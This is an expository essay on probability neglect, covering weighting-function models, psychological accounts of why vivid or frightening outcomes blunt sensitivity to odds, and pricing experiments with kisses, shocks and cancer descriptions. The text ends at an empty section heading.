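# Probability neglect when catastrophic outcomes are emotionally vivid

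## What probability neglect is and what would show it

Probability neglect is the tendency to respond to how good or bad a possible outcome is while ignoring how likely it is. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this tendency in *Probability Neglect* (2002). In one experiment he describes, the median price people would pay to avoid a painful electric shock was $7 when the chance of the shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. The shock was 99 times as likely in the second case, but the median price was only $3 higher. Sunstein argues that intense emotion draws people's attention to the outcome and away from its likelihood. He thinks this helps explain why people stop flying after a crash, why neighbours of a waste site are not reassured by low risk estimates, and why governments regulate remote dangers at great cost. Psychologists have also tried to find out whether people in such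 cases ignore probabilities or do something else that produces the same behaviour.

The usual benchmark is *expected value*, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If the person above would pay $20 to escape a certain shock, her expected loss is 20 cents at 1% and $19.80 at 99%. Paying $7 at 1% is thirty-five times the expected loss, and paying $10 at 99% is about half of it, so neglect can produce underreaction as well as overreaction. Paying more than the expected loss is not itself a sign of neglect. In Sunstein's example, a person pays $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing $900, which may simply be risk aversion. It would be a sign of neglect if the same person would also pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of the same loss.

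Sunstein's claim is about *affect-rich* outcomes, which arouse relatively strong feeling. *Affect-poor* outcomes arouse relatively weak feeling. Psychologists use "affect" to mean the felt goodness or badness of a thing. The comparison is between outcomes of equal monetary value, such as a $20 fine and a shock that someone would pay $20 to escape. Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, stress that the distinction is one of degree, since losing money upsets people too. *Vividness* is different from affect and refers to how clearly a person can picture the outcome. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, list it among the factors that influence people's feelings about a risk but have little effect on their considered judgment of it. Vivid outcomes are often affect-rich, but not always, since a person can picture a tax form in detail and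 feel very little.

### The weighting function

People may not multiply an outcome by its probability. A *decision weight* is the weight that an outcome actually receives in a choice, whatever its probability. *Cumulative prospect theory*, a model of risky choice by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, multiplies the subjective value of each outcome by its decision weight and sums the products. A *probability weighting function* is the curve that turns stated probabilities into these weights. Pachur and Hertwig (2019), in *The weight of uncertain events*, give a frequently used version with two parameters:

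w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

The exponent γ (gamma), called *probability sensitivity*, sets how much the weight changes as the probability changes. The multiplier δ (delta), called *elevation*, sets how high the curve lies. For losses, a higher curve means more risk aversion. An impossible outcome always gets a weight of 0 and a certain one a weight of 1, so γ and δ affect only the weights of probabilities in between.

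When δ is 1, the effect of raising the probability of a loss from 0.1% to 10% depends on γ. At γ = 1 the weight equals the probability, so it rises 100-fold. At γ = 0.5 the powers become square roots. The weight is then 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.999), or about 0.03, at 0.1% and 0.316 / (0.316 + 0.949), or 0.25, at 10%, which is about an eightfold rise. At γ = 0 every power equals 1, so the weight is one half at every probability between 0 and 1. The table adds a higher curve, with δ = 4.

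| γ | δ | Weight at 0.1% | Weight at 10% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 100-fold |
| 1 | 4 | 0.004 | 0.31 | 77-fold |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 8-fold |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 5-fold |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | none |
| 0 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | none |

### Four patterns that look alike

Discussions of fear and risk often confuse four things that are distinct in the formula: overweighting small chances, a flatter curve, a higher curve, and ignoring probability completely.

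Someone overweights a small chance when its decision weight exceeds its probability. At γ = 0.5 and δ = 1, the decision weight of a 0.1% chance is about thirty times its probability. Someone who overweights a remote loss will pay too much to insure against it, but will pay a good deal more if the loss becomes likelier. Most anecdotes of panic involve only an extravagant price at one small probability, so they cannot show that anyone has ignored the odds.

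A flatter curve means a low γ. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) proposed that the curve is flatter for affect-rich outcomes. On their account, people react more strongly to the steps from impossible to possible and from certain to nearly certain when an outcome is affect-rich. They react less strongly to changes in between, though they still respond to them.

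A higher curve means that δ has risen, but γ may not have changed. The person in the table's second row treats a 10% chance of loss as though it were 31%. She dreads the risk at every level, but her dread still rises closely with the probability.

In the strict sense, probability neglect means ignoring probability entirely. A person can do this without using a weighting curve by following the *minimax rule*, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, whatever the probabilities. Suppose one medicine carries a 2% chance of memory loss, which a patient would pay $100 to avoid, and another carries a 60% chance of fatigue, which she would pay $15 to avoid. The expected losses are $2 and $9, so she would choose the first medicine if she were minimising expected loss. Under the minimax rule she would choose the second, even if the chance of memory loss fell to one in a million.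 A weighting function with γ = 0 leads to the same choice, because it gives both side effects the same weight and they then differ only in how bad they are. Outright neglect is therefore the limit of increasingly flat weighting curves, and a person with a γ of 0.02 would be very hard to distinguish from one who ignored the probabilities.

Sunstein uses the term more loosely than the strict sense. He holds that under strong emotion, large differences in probability matter far less than standard theory predicts, not that people are indifferent to them. He also remarks in passing that prospect theory itself could be read as describing a form of neglect. This looser usage makes the claim rather easy to confirm, since almost any response that varies less than proportionally with probability would support it, though it may be good enough for a lawyer who wants to predict what regulation the public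 will demand.

The two parameters are also less separate than their names suggest. In the table, raising δ from 1 to 4 at γ = 0.5 cuts the increase from eightfold to fivefold, because a weight cannot exceed 1 and the higher curve has less room to rise. *Measuring Probabilistic Risk Attitudes*, published in *Management Science*, treats earlier measures of this kind as heuristic proxies. It offers formal measures of two underlying factors, the motivational "attractiveness" of a gamble and the cognitive "discriminability" of probabilities. A low fitted γ suggests something about how someone handles probability but does not establish it.

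Probability neglect also differs from getting the probability wrong. After a week of news about a plane crash, a traveller may believe that flying is a hundred times more dangerous than it is and cancel her trip as a result. Her mistake comes from the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. She is still responding to a probability, although her estimate is wrong. A traveller who neglects probability accepts the true figure but cancels anyway, and would have cancelled even if the figure were a hundred times lower. Sunstein makes the same distinction and concedes that in practice it is often hard to know whether neglect or misjudgement explains people's behaviour.

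### Why a flat response need not be an error

Suppose a precaution costs $1 and prevents a loss of $1,000. The expected saving is $1,000 times the probability of the loss, so the precaution is worth taking at any probability above 0.1%. That saving is $10 at 1% and $200 at 20%, so someone who says yes at both probabilities is consistent. An observer who saw only those two answers might still conclude that she ignored a twentyfold difference in risk. The most she would pay should be higher at 20% than at 1%, but a yes-or-no question does not reveal that amount. Many decisions about catastrophes are like this, because the loss is far larger than the cost of guarding against it.

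Even the most a person would pay to avoid a risk can be limited by her budget. A household with $500 to spare, facing a loss it values at $1 million, has reason to spend all $500 when the risk is 1% and can spend no more when it is 20%.

Distrust also makes answers vary less with the stated probability, but for a different reason. Suppose a resident near a waste site privately puts the chance of harm at 10%, and gives the official figure and her own guess equal weight. Her final estimate will be 5.5% if officials announce 1%, and 15% if they announce 20%. The official figure is twenty times higher in the second case, but her estimate is less than three times higher. Even if she acts in exact proportion to her beliefs, she will still seem to give probability little weight. Whether she is right to distrust the officials depends on their record, and can't be determined from how much she would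 pay to avoid the risk.

Fear can also be part of what people pay to avoid. Sunstein mentions travellers who admit that the risk of flying is tiny but stay home partly to spare themselves the anxiety. In the opening case, if escaping the wait for a possible shock is worth about $7 to the person, whatever the odds, and avoiding the shock itself is worth only about $3, she should pay $7.03 at 1% and $9.97 at 99%. These are very nearly the prices she gave, and they weight every probability exactly as expected value requires. The weighting function fits the same two prices with δ = 1, a γ of about 0.08 and a shock worth $17 to avoid. The prices are therefore compatible both with almost complete neglect of probability and with no neglect in the decision, although in the second case the fear itself does not vary with the odds.

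Another difficulty is that hardly anyone has a feel for very small probabilities. Risks of 4 in 100,000 and 7 in 100,000 both seem small. If separate groups each see one figure, they may well name similar prices, although anyone who saw both would prefer the lower risk. Sunstein accepts this explanation for comparisons between groups but doubts that it accounts for everything, because in several studies people who saw different risks together still adjusted their prices very little. He also thinks an individual can sensibly treat a remote risk as zero. This does not apply to a regulator, because a risk of 1 in 500,000 faced by 200 million people amounts to 400 expected cases.

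Sometimes people cannot assign a probability to an outcome. Sunstein allows that they might then do well to focus on the worst case, under what he calls the maximin principle (the minimax rule stated for payoffs instead of losses). Evidence of neglect therefore has to come from situations in which people had a probability and could have used it.

### What a good test needs

Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, look for neglect by comparing pairs of situations that share the same dreadful outcome but differ in probability. Two probabilities are the minimum for such a test, and they may not be enough, since the shock prices can be read in two ways. A third question, about a shock that is sure to happen, would separate the two readings. If the person pays to end her fear, her price should rise only from $9.97 to $10 as the chance goes from 99%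 to 100%, whereas on the flat curve it should jump from $10 to $17. A good test therefore states several probabilities and places some of them near the ends of the scale. Suter and colleagues used values as extreme as 0.3% and 98% for a related reason. Cumulative prospect theory predicts very high sensitivity to probability near the ends, while the minimax rule predicts none anywhere.

The test also needs an affect-poor comparison. People respond weakly to differences among small probabilities even when nothing frightening is at stake, so a weak response to the probability of a shock would not by itself show that emotion was the cause. The two outcomes must also match in value, or an effect of value could be mistaken for an effect of emotion. Researchers usually match them by *willingness to pay*, the most a person says they would pay to obtain or avoid something. Rottenstreich and Hsee set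 their money outcomes at the median figure from a pilot group. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, refined this by using each participant's own figures, so that a person who would pay 20 francs to avoid a fever later faced a possible loss of exactly 20 francs. They could then measure an *affect gap*, the difference between a person's choices among affect-rich options and the same person's choices among affect-poor options of matched monetary value. The matching is imperfect because, as Suter and colleagues concede, a stated price may not capture what a side effect is worth to someone, and because a fever differs from a monetary loss in more than the emotion it arouses.

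The response must also be able to vary by degree, as a price can, or a long series of choices with changing probabilities. A single yes or no shows only which side of a threshold the person is on.

Averages across people can also mislead. Suppose half of a group weight probabilities exactly (γ = 1) and half ignore them (γ = 0, with δ = 1). As the chance of a loss rises from 0.1% to 10%, the group's average weight rises from 0.25 to 0.30. A researcher who fitted one curve to the averages would describe a typical person who responds only weakly to probability, although nobody in the group does. The researcher needs many answers from each participant to tell who neglects probability and who merely discounts it.

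## Why vivid outcomes might blunt attention to probability

Most explanations of probability neglect start with the picture people form of an outcome. Someone who imagines a plane crash pictures the same fall and fire whether the chance of a crash is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10 million. If that picture causes her fear, and her fear determines what she does, the odds will make little difference to her behaviour. Rival explanations are that fear leaves people too little mental capacity to think about the odds, or that something other than fear causes the neglect.

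### Risk as feelings

Loewenstein and colleagues call their version of this idea the *risk-as-feelings hypothesis*. They distinguish the emotions a person expects to feel later, such as regret over a lost bet, from the emotions she feels while deciding, such as dread. Standard theories of choice can treat later regret as part of the outcome and weight it by its probability, but they leave out the dread she feels while deciding. According to the hypothesis, this dread often prevails when it conflicts with her considered judgment.

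Loewenstein and colleagues give the example of a lottery. People imagine winning in much the same way whether the chance is 1 in 10 million or 1 in 10,000, but they imagine winning $10 million very differently from winning $10,000. Their feelings should therefore vary with the prize and hardly at all with the chance of winning it. Loewenstein and colleagues still expect fear to rise sharply when a harm goes from impossible to possible, because people then have something to worry about, and to rise little as the probability increases further. They cite a study in which Viscusi and Magat asked people about poisoning from an insect spray. People would pay considerably more to cut the risk from 5 in 10,000 to zero than from 15 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, although the second cut removes twice as much risk.

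For the hypothesis to hold, feelings must be insensitive to probability and must also drive behaviour. There is some evidence for the first condition. In several older experiments, people's bodily reactions before an electric shock barely changed with the probability of receiving it. Weber and Hsee asked people to name the most they would pay for various risky investments and to rate how worried they would be while waiting for the result. The prices varied significantly with probability, but the worry ratings did not. This result supports the first condition but casts some doubt on the second, since the prices evidently did not just follow the worry. Investments may arouse too little emotion for worry to determine what people would pay.

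The evidence that feelings drive behaviour is less direct. Johnson and colleagues found that people would pay more for flight insurance covering death from "terrorist acts" than for insurance covering death from "all possible causes". Terrorism is one of those causes, so death from terrorism cannot be more likely than death from any cause, but it is much easier to picture. Loewenstein and colleagues also asked 115 students to imagine that their taxi driver was drunk and that the only alternative was a five-mile walk. The students thought they would be more worried than the average student and more likely to get out. The larger the difference they saw between themselves and the average student in worry, the larger the difference they tended to see in behaviour, with a correlation of 0.58. But students may have inferred how worried they would be from their belief that they would get out.

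Shiv and Huber came closer to a causal test by asking people to choose between products, some of which had a frightening drawback, such as a computer with no protection against power surges. Telling people to think about their feelings made them give the drawback more weight, but not if they were also told not to picture using the product. This suggests that feelings affect choices through imagery. The experiment did not vary the odds, so it doesn't show whether imagery makes people insensitive to them. If people who avoided picturing a shock still named nearly the same price for a 1% chance of it as for a 99% chance, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

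### Valuation by feeling and by calculation

Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, found a similar insensitivity to quantity. They distinguish *valuation by calculation*, in which a person works out what something is worth, from *valuation by feeling*, in which she goes by her emotional reaction to it. Suppose a charity asks for money to treat either one injured dog or four. A donor who calculates at $10 a dog will offer $10 for one or $40 for four, while a donor who goes by her feelings might offer $20 in both cases. In their studies, people who relied on feeling distinguished sharply between nothing and something but were largely insensitive to further increases, while people who relied on calculation responded more evenly.

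Hsee and Rottenstreich cautiously conjecture that what holds for quantity also holds for probability. If they are right, a person who values by feeling will care whether a shock is possible but very little about how likely it is. A clear test is to prompt people to calculate, which should make their prices follow the odds more closely even though the outcome is just as frightening. If it didn't, the distinction between feeling and calculation would not explain probability neglect.

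If people value outcomes by feeling, they should also neglect the size of a disaster. A thousand deaths and a hundred thousand deaths may arouse much the same horror, in which case people would neglect both the probability and the size of the loss, the two numbers needed to calculate an expected loss. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade make a related argument in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*. They treat the dollar amounts that people name in surveys about public goods, and that jurors award as punitive damages, as expressions of attitude based on "affective valuation", which would explain why these amounts vary so little with the scale of the problem.

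This is in some tension with the lottery example, in which a bigger prize does arouse a stronger feeling. Perhaps feelings depend on what a single mental image can show. A mansion looks different from a used car, but a hundred thousand deaths are hard to picture as anything other than one death or a crowd.

### Savouring and dread

Strong feeling might raise the whole weighting curve without flattening it, as Rottenstreich and Shu proposed in 2004 in a passage that Suter and colleagues quote. People may savour the prospect of an affect-rich prize and dread an affect-rich loss, which would increase the gamble's positive or negative value "at every probability". In the weighting function, δ would rise and γ could stay the same.

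To see how this differs from flattening, suppose someone would pay $20 to escape a certain shock, and compare the shock with a $20 fine. If she weights the fine exactly by its probability, she would pay $2 to avoid a 10% chance of it and $18 to avoid a 90% chance. If dread raises δ to 4 for the shock and leaves γ at 1, she would pay about $6 at 10% and about $19.50 at 90%. If the curve is flatter instead, with γ at 0.5 and δ at 1, she would pay $5 and $15. The two accounts give similar amounts at 10%, but at 90% she would pay more than the fine's $18 under the dread account and less under flattening. So if people would pay little to avoid a very likely shock, that would count against the dread account, at least as a complete explanation.

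This explanation works only if the dread comes from uncertainty. If dread just made the shock seem worse, people would also pay more to avoid a certain shock. The researcher, who matches the outcomes by willingness to pay, would then compare the shock with a larger fine, which would cancel the effect.

### Sorting risks into categories

Schley, Chan and colleagues (2020) agree in *How Categorization Shapes the Probability Weighting Function* that people picture a safe car when the chance of a crash is 0% and a crashed car when it is any higher, and that they picture much the same thing at 10% as at 20%. They treat this as one case of a general tendency to sort risks into categories such as "not happening", "a chance" and "happening", and to notice a change in probability mainly when it moves a risk from one category to another.

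A 99% chance of a crash and a certain crash call up the same picture, so the picture alone does not explain why a price would jump between them, unless people also picture a lucky escape. If people treat "certainly happening" as a category of its own, that would explain a jump.

Schley and colleagues argue that people sort probabilities into more than three categories and that the situation determines where the boundaries fall. They compare probability to liquid in a glass cylinder. On a plain cylinder, people can easily recognise only empty and full, but a line halfway up helps them tell amounts just below it from amounts just above. The first digit of a percentage may work like such a line, so that the step from 18% to 22% seems larger than the step from 12% to 16%.

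Schley and colleagues tested this with pairs of gambles of equal expected value. In one pair, the riskier gamble gives a 1% chance of $20 and a 12% chance of $5, and the safer one gives a 16% chance of $5. In another, the riskier gamble gives a 1% chance of $20 and an 18% chance of $5, and the safer one gives a 22% chance of $5. The safer gamble raises the chance of $5 by four percentage points in both pairs, but that increase crosses 20% only in the second. If categories matter, more people should choose the safer gamble in the second pair. The researchers report that sensitivity to probability depends on how people represent the categories.

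These gambles involve only a few dollars, so categories can affect sensitivity to probability without strong emotion. The account needs a further assumption to explain why people respond less to the odds of a shock than to the odds of a fine. For example, frightened people might use fewer categories. Someone who sorts every outcome into "safe" or "crash" has only one boundary, at zero.

### Mukherjee's two systems

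Mukherjee proposed a formula in 2010 that lets feeling and calculation contribute to the same decision. As Suter and colleagues present it, the value of a gamble is

V = w(1/n)Σx^α + (1 − w)kΣpx

Here x stands for each outcome, p for its probability and n for the number of outcomes. The first part represents an affective system, which averages the outcomes and leaves out their probabilities, although it distinguishes possible outcomes from impossible ones. The exponent α is below 1, so the affective system responds less to each further increase in an outcome. The second part represents a deliberate system and is the expected value multiplied by a scaling constant k. The weight w sets the influence of the affective system, and Mukherjee expected it to be higher for affect-rich outcomes.

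In a gamble that leads either to a loss of 100, written as a positive number, or to nothing, with α = 0.5 and k = 1, the affective part averages the square root of 100, which is 10, with 0. It is therefore 5w at every probability between 0 and 1. The deliberate part is 1 × (1 − w) at a 1% chance of loss and 10 × (1 − w) at 10%. When w is 0.5, the value is 2.5 + 0.5 = 3 at 1% and 2.5 + 5 = 7.5 at 10%. At 100% only one outcome is possible, so n falls to 1 and the affective part doubles to 10w.

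| w | Value at 1% | Value at 10% | Increase from 1% to 10% | Value at 99% | Value at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10-fold | 99 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 2.5-fold | 52 | 55 |
| 0.9 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 1.2-fold | 14.4 | 19 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | none | 5 | 10 |

As w rises, the response to probability flattens between the ends and a jump appears at each end. Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed this shape for affect-rich outcomes. Strict probability neglect is the case where w is 1. For this gamble, w would have to be about 0.98 to match the rise from $7 to $10 in the shock prices.

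A high w is hard to interpret, however, because k can offset it. When w is 0.9 and k is 9, the value in the example rises 2.5-fold as the probability rises from 1% to 10%, exactly as it does when w is 0.5 and k is 1. Also, because the affective part is an average, describing "nothing" as two separate harmless outcomes raises n from 2 to 3 and reduces the affective part by a third, though the danger is the same. Evidence that such descriptions don't change people's choices would count against the formula as it stands.

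If w varies between people as well as between outcomes, people who habitually rely on their feelings should weight probabilities differently from those who don't. Mukherjee (2011), in *Thinking styles and risky decision‐making*, found that thinking styles help predict risky choices. But when Suter and colleagues fitted the formula to people's choices, it did no better than prospect theory and the minimax rule.

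### Does strong feeling use up mental capacity?

Under all of these accounts, a person can read the figure of 1%, understand it and still be just as frightened as before. But she might also pay less attention to the probability in the first place. Pachur and colleagues discuss the idea that affect acts "as a spotlight" on outcomes. If it does, people should look up probabilities less often when the outcomes are affect-rich. Researchers can check this by recording what people look at before they choose.

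A related explanation is that strong feeling takes up the mental capacity people need to weigh outcomes by their probabilities. Loewenstein and colleagues describe research suggesting that fear interrupts thought and redirects it towards possible danger. Multiplying each outcome by its probability takes more effort than comparing the worst outcomes, so a frightened person may fall back on the minimax rule. Suter and colleagues point out that people also tend to use simpler rules when time is short.

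If fear blunts attention to probability by using up mental capacity, other burdens on that capacity should have the same effect. Time pressure or worry about an unrelated exam should also make people less sensitive to the odds of losing money. The risk-as-feelings hypothesis holds that the feeling matters as a reaction to the risk itself. Loewenstein and colleagues cite earlier work by Schwarz and Clore, who found that feelings have much less influence on a judgment once people attribute them to something irrelevant. An experimenter could therefore try to separate the two explanations by persuading nervous participants that strong coffee had caused their nerves. If they then paid more attention to the odds, the meaning of the feeling would seem to matter more than the capacity it uses, since they would be just as nervous as before.

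### Are some outcomes just hard to put in numbers?

McGraw, Shafir and Todorov suggested in 2010 that emotion may not be what blunts attention to probability. Most experiments describe the affect-poor outcome as a sum of money and the affect-rich one in words. People can easily work out that 10% of $20 is $2, but to do the same for an electric shock, they must first decide what the shock is worth in money. If they skip that step, they may name a price for the shock itself and lower it only slightly to account for the probability.

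This explanation predicts that people will be just as insensitive to the odds of dull outcomes that have no number attached, such as winning a stapler. It also predicts that people will respond normally to the odds of a shock once they see a price beside it. If either prediction failed, the missing number could not fully explain the effect. McGraw and colleagues found support for their view with ordinary consumer goods. Pachur and colleagues doubt that the missing number accounts for most of the effect, because people were less sensitive to the odds of upsetting side effects than of mild ones, even though the experimenters described both in words.

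## Pricing experiments with imagined kisses, shocks and cancers

Rottenstreich and Hsee first tested their idea with a pleasant outcome. According to *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), 40 people chose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50 in cash. Of those who imagined they were certain to get their choice, 35% preferred the kiss. The others imagined only a 1% chance of getting their choice, and 70% of them preferred the kiss.

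Neither prospect theory nor expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, allows this pattern. Both multiply the value of a prize by a weight that depends only on its probability. Suppose someone prefers the $50 because the kiss is worth only $40 to her, and she gives a 1% chance a weight of 0.05. A 1% chance of the cash is then worth $2.50 to her and a 1% chance of the kiss is worth $2, so she should still choose the cash. Any other weight leads to the same choice if it applies to both prizes. She will switch only if the chance of the kiss gets a weight above 0.0625 while the weight for the cash stays at 0.05. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee therefore suggest that weights may be independent of the outcome when only the amount of money differs, but not when the outcomes differ in the feeling they arouse.

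They also took the reversal as support for their flatter, or "more S-shaped", weighting curve for affect-rich outcomes. The kiss experiment cannot establish that shape, because it included only one probability short of certainty. A flatter curve (γ = 0.5, δ = 1) gives a 1% chance a weight of about 0.09, but so does a higher curve (γ = 1, δ = 10). People whose curve is higher because they savour the thought of a kiss would therefore switch just as readily as people whose curve is flatter. The two curves differ at high probabilities, where a 99% chance gets a weight of 0.91 on the flatter curve and 0.999 on the higher one.

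The experiment was also very small. Its figures fit two groups of 20, with 14 people choosing the kiss when the chance was 1% and 7 choosing it when it was certain. If the odds made no difference to people's choices, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100 (p = 0.027). If one of the 14 had chosen the cash instead, p would have risen to 0.058, above the conventional cut-off of 0.05.

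### The replication

Klein and colleagues repeated the kiss experiment with 7,218 people. It was one of 28 published findings they retested, using samples from 36 countries and territories and a plan that other researchers had reviewed in advance. This time 47% of people chose the kiss at a 1% chance and 51% chose it at certainty. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, and in the opposite direction to the original. In standard deviations (Cohen's d), it is −0.08 (95% confidence interval −0.13 to −0.03), compared with 0.74 in the original.

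The kiss result is hard to defend after this replication. The new sample was about 180 times as large as the original. Participants split evenly when the outcomes were certain, which left plenty of room for a shift towards the kiss at a 1% chance. Differences in culture or in whether people took part in a laboratory are unlikely to explain the new result, because Klein and colleagues found that such differences explained very little of the variation in their 28 results.

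The replication did not repeat the experiment with shocks. It included no frightening outcome, no prices and no probability between 1% and certainty, so people could still neglect the odds of something they fear even if they do not neglect the odds of a kiss. The replication atlas kept by FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists only this one attempt for *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, though the list may be incomplete. In the project as a whole, 15 of the 28 findings replicated and the median effect size fell from 0.60 to 0.15, which is a reason for some caution about the shock prices too.

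### What people would pay to avoid a shock

In the shock experiment, Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people to imagine taking part in a study that carried some chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock". Others imagined some chance of a $20 penalty instead. Each person saw one probability and named the most they would pay to avoid taking part. Sunstein reports the median prices at 1% and 99%, and Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) report the price of avoiding a certain shock in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*.

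| Chance of the bad outcome | Median price to avoid the shock | Median price to avoid losing $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $7 | $1 |
| 99% | $10 | $18 |
| 100% | $19.86 | not given |

The price of avoiding the cash loss rose 18-fold between 1% and 99%, while the price of avoiding the shock rose by less than half. The shock price at certainty helps explain this difference, because the last percentage point added nearly $10, while the 98 points before it added $3. Rottenstreich and Hsee's curve requires such a jump. Someone who weighted the shock in exact proportion to its probability and paid a fixed $7 or so to escape the fear of waiting would have offered only about $10 to avoid a certain shock.

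People offered $8 less to avoid a 99% chance of the shock than to avoid a 99% chance of losing $20, which is also evidence against the idea that dread simply raises the whole curve. If each outcome is assumed to be worth $20, the weighting function gives the cash prices when γ is about 0.56 and δ about 0.69, and the shock prices when γ is about 0.07 and δ about 0.73, so nearly all of the difference is in γ, the sensitivity to probability.

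These values fit the medians but do not test the formula, because a two-parameter curve can pass exactly through any two points of this kind. Nobody priced a 10% or a 50% chance of a shock, so the flat middle of the curve is inferred from its two ends. The prices also came from separate groups, so they do not show whether any one person's curve was flat.

The medians also don't fit neglect in the strict sense. Someone following the minimax rule would compare the price with the worst that could happen if she didn't pay, which is the shock, however unlikely. She should therefore be willing to pay up to about $20 even at a 1% chance, but the median was $7. People seem to have lowered their price considerably because the shock might not happen, and by almost as much when it was nearly certain as when it was very unlikely.

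### Was the missing price to blame?

One possible reason for such a crude reduction, given by McGraw, Shafir and Todorov in *Valuing Money and Things* (2010), is that a shock has no price. They report that the resulting insensitivity to the odds can reverse people's preferences, as in the original kiss experiment, and they treat Rottenstreich and Hsee's results as a special case.

Their title mentions that a $20 item can be worth both more and less than $20, and the shock prices illustrate how. Suppose someone decides that avoiding a shock is worth $20 and that avoiding a mere chance of one must be worth less. She has no stated dollar amount to multiply by the probability, so she takes off roughly half and offers about $10 whether the chance is 1% or 99%. Compared with someone facing a $20 penalty, she overpays at 1% and underpays at 99%, and she could do so without feeling strong emotion.

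The objection also applies to the kiss experiment, where the alternative was cash too. Neither experiment can therefore separate the effect of feeling from the effect of the missing price. Researchers can separate them by keeping the outcome and adding a price, as later researchers did when they printed prices beside the side effects of medicines. They can also describe the same harm in words to everyone and change only how upsetting the description is.

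### Cancers described plainly and vividly

Sunstein had already tried changing only the description, though with a different aim. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, a question taken from a regulatory decision the US Environmental Protection Agency then faced. The risk was 1 in 1,000,000 for some students and 1 in 100,000 for others. Half of the groups read only that the risk was of cancer, while the other half also read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and that it eats away at the internal organs. The students ticked one of seven amounts: $0, $25, $50, $100, $200, $400, or $800 or more.

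Sunstein and Zeckhauser, an economist at Harvard, asked 67 Harvard law students the same questions in 2008. The table gives each group's mean, followed by the median in brackets and the number of students. Sunstein does not list the sizes of the Chicago groups, but they can be calculated from his averages.

| Students | Risk eliminated | Plain description | Vivid description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 1 in 1,000,000 | $71.25 ($25), 20 students | $132.95 ($100), 22 students |
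| Chicago | 1 in 100,000 | $194.44 ($100), 18 students | $241.30 ($100), 23 students |
| Harvard | 1 in 1,000,000 | $59.21 ($25), 19 students | $211.67 ($200), 15 students |
| Harvard | 1 in 100,000 | $241.25 ($100), 20 students | $250.00 ($100), 13 students |

Students in every group were less sensitive to the risk than expected value requires. When the risk was ten times higher, the overall mean price in Chicago was only about twice as high, at $220.73 compared with $103.57. That difference was statistically significant, so the students did not ignore the odds.

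The vivid description made people less sensitive to risk if sensitivity is measured by the percentage increase in price, but hardly so if it is measured in dollars. In Chicago, the tenfold increase in risk raised the mean price by $123, or 173%, under the plain description and by $108, or 81%, under the vivid one. The percentages are the better guide because the vivid description may have made the cancer seem worse. If people multiply the badness of an outcome by a decision weight, a cancer that seems twice as bad should double the price at both levels of risk, which would double the dollar increase but leave the percentage increase unchanged.

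Sunstein acknowledges that the difference between the two Chicago increases was not statistically significant, though he calls the result "highly suggestive". With about 20 students in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. The effect of the vivid description on the overall price was not significant either (p = 0.19).

The Harvard result is much stronger. Under the plain description, the mean price was about four times higher for the larger risk, but under the vivid description it was only 18% higher. The median under the vivid description even fell, from $200 for the smaller risk to $100 for the larger. Zeckhauser and Sunstein report a highly significant difference between the two descriptions but do not name the test. They also report a highly significant difference between the two risks (z = 3.398). They place this difference under the vivid description, which must be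 a slip, because their table shows the large difference under the plain one.

The two experiments together had 150 students. The mean price rose about 3.4-fold under the plain description, from about $65 to $219, and about 1.5-fold under the vivid one, from about $165 to $244. With tiny probabilities and δ near 1, a γ of 0.5 would produce a rise of about 3.2-fold. The students who read the plain description were therefore about as sensitive to the odds as the people who priced the $20 penalty, even though cancer has no set dollar value. The lack of a dollar value cannot explain why the students who read the vivid description were less sensitive, because neither description gave one.

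The contrast is more dramatic in the medians. In Chicago the median rose from $25 to $100 under the plain description and stayed at $100 under the vivid one. Sunstein himself warns against relying on the medians, though. Students whose true figure lay between $25 and $200 could choose only $50 or $100, so quite different underlying prices could produce the same median. The means have a different weakness, because a student who would have paid $5,000 had to tick "$800 or more".

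A limited budget could also produce the pattern without any neglect. Suppose a student can spare $250 and would otherwise pay in exact proportion to the risk. If she values removing the lower risk of the plainly described cancer at $30 and the higher risk at $300, she will offer $30 and then $250. If the vivid description makes the cancer seem five times as bad, those values become $150 and $1,500, but she can offer only $150 and then $250. Her price rises more than eightfold in the first case and by two thirds in the second, although she considers the odds in both. Using much smaller stakes or asking about a wider range of risks would help to rule this out. Even if budgets explained the pattern, the overpayment at the lower risk would remain. Students who offer $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000,000 risk are paying $100 million for each cancer prevented, whereas the same offer for a 1 in 100,000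 risk amounts to $10 million.

Some insensitivity would probably remain even with a very dull description. Sunstein cites a study of serious road injuries by Jones-Lee and colleagues, in which people would pay only 20% more to cut the risk by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000. The study didn't describe the injuries in gruesome terms, yet people responded about as weakly to the difference in risk as the Harvard students did when the cancer was described vividly. But the word "cancer" frightens people by itself. If the plain description was already rather upsetting, the arsenic experiments may understate the effect of strong feeling.

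### What people would demand to accept a shock

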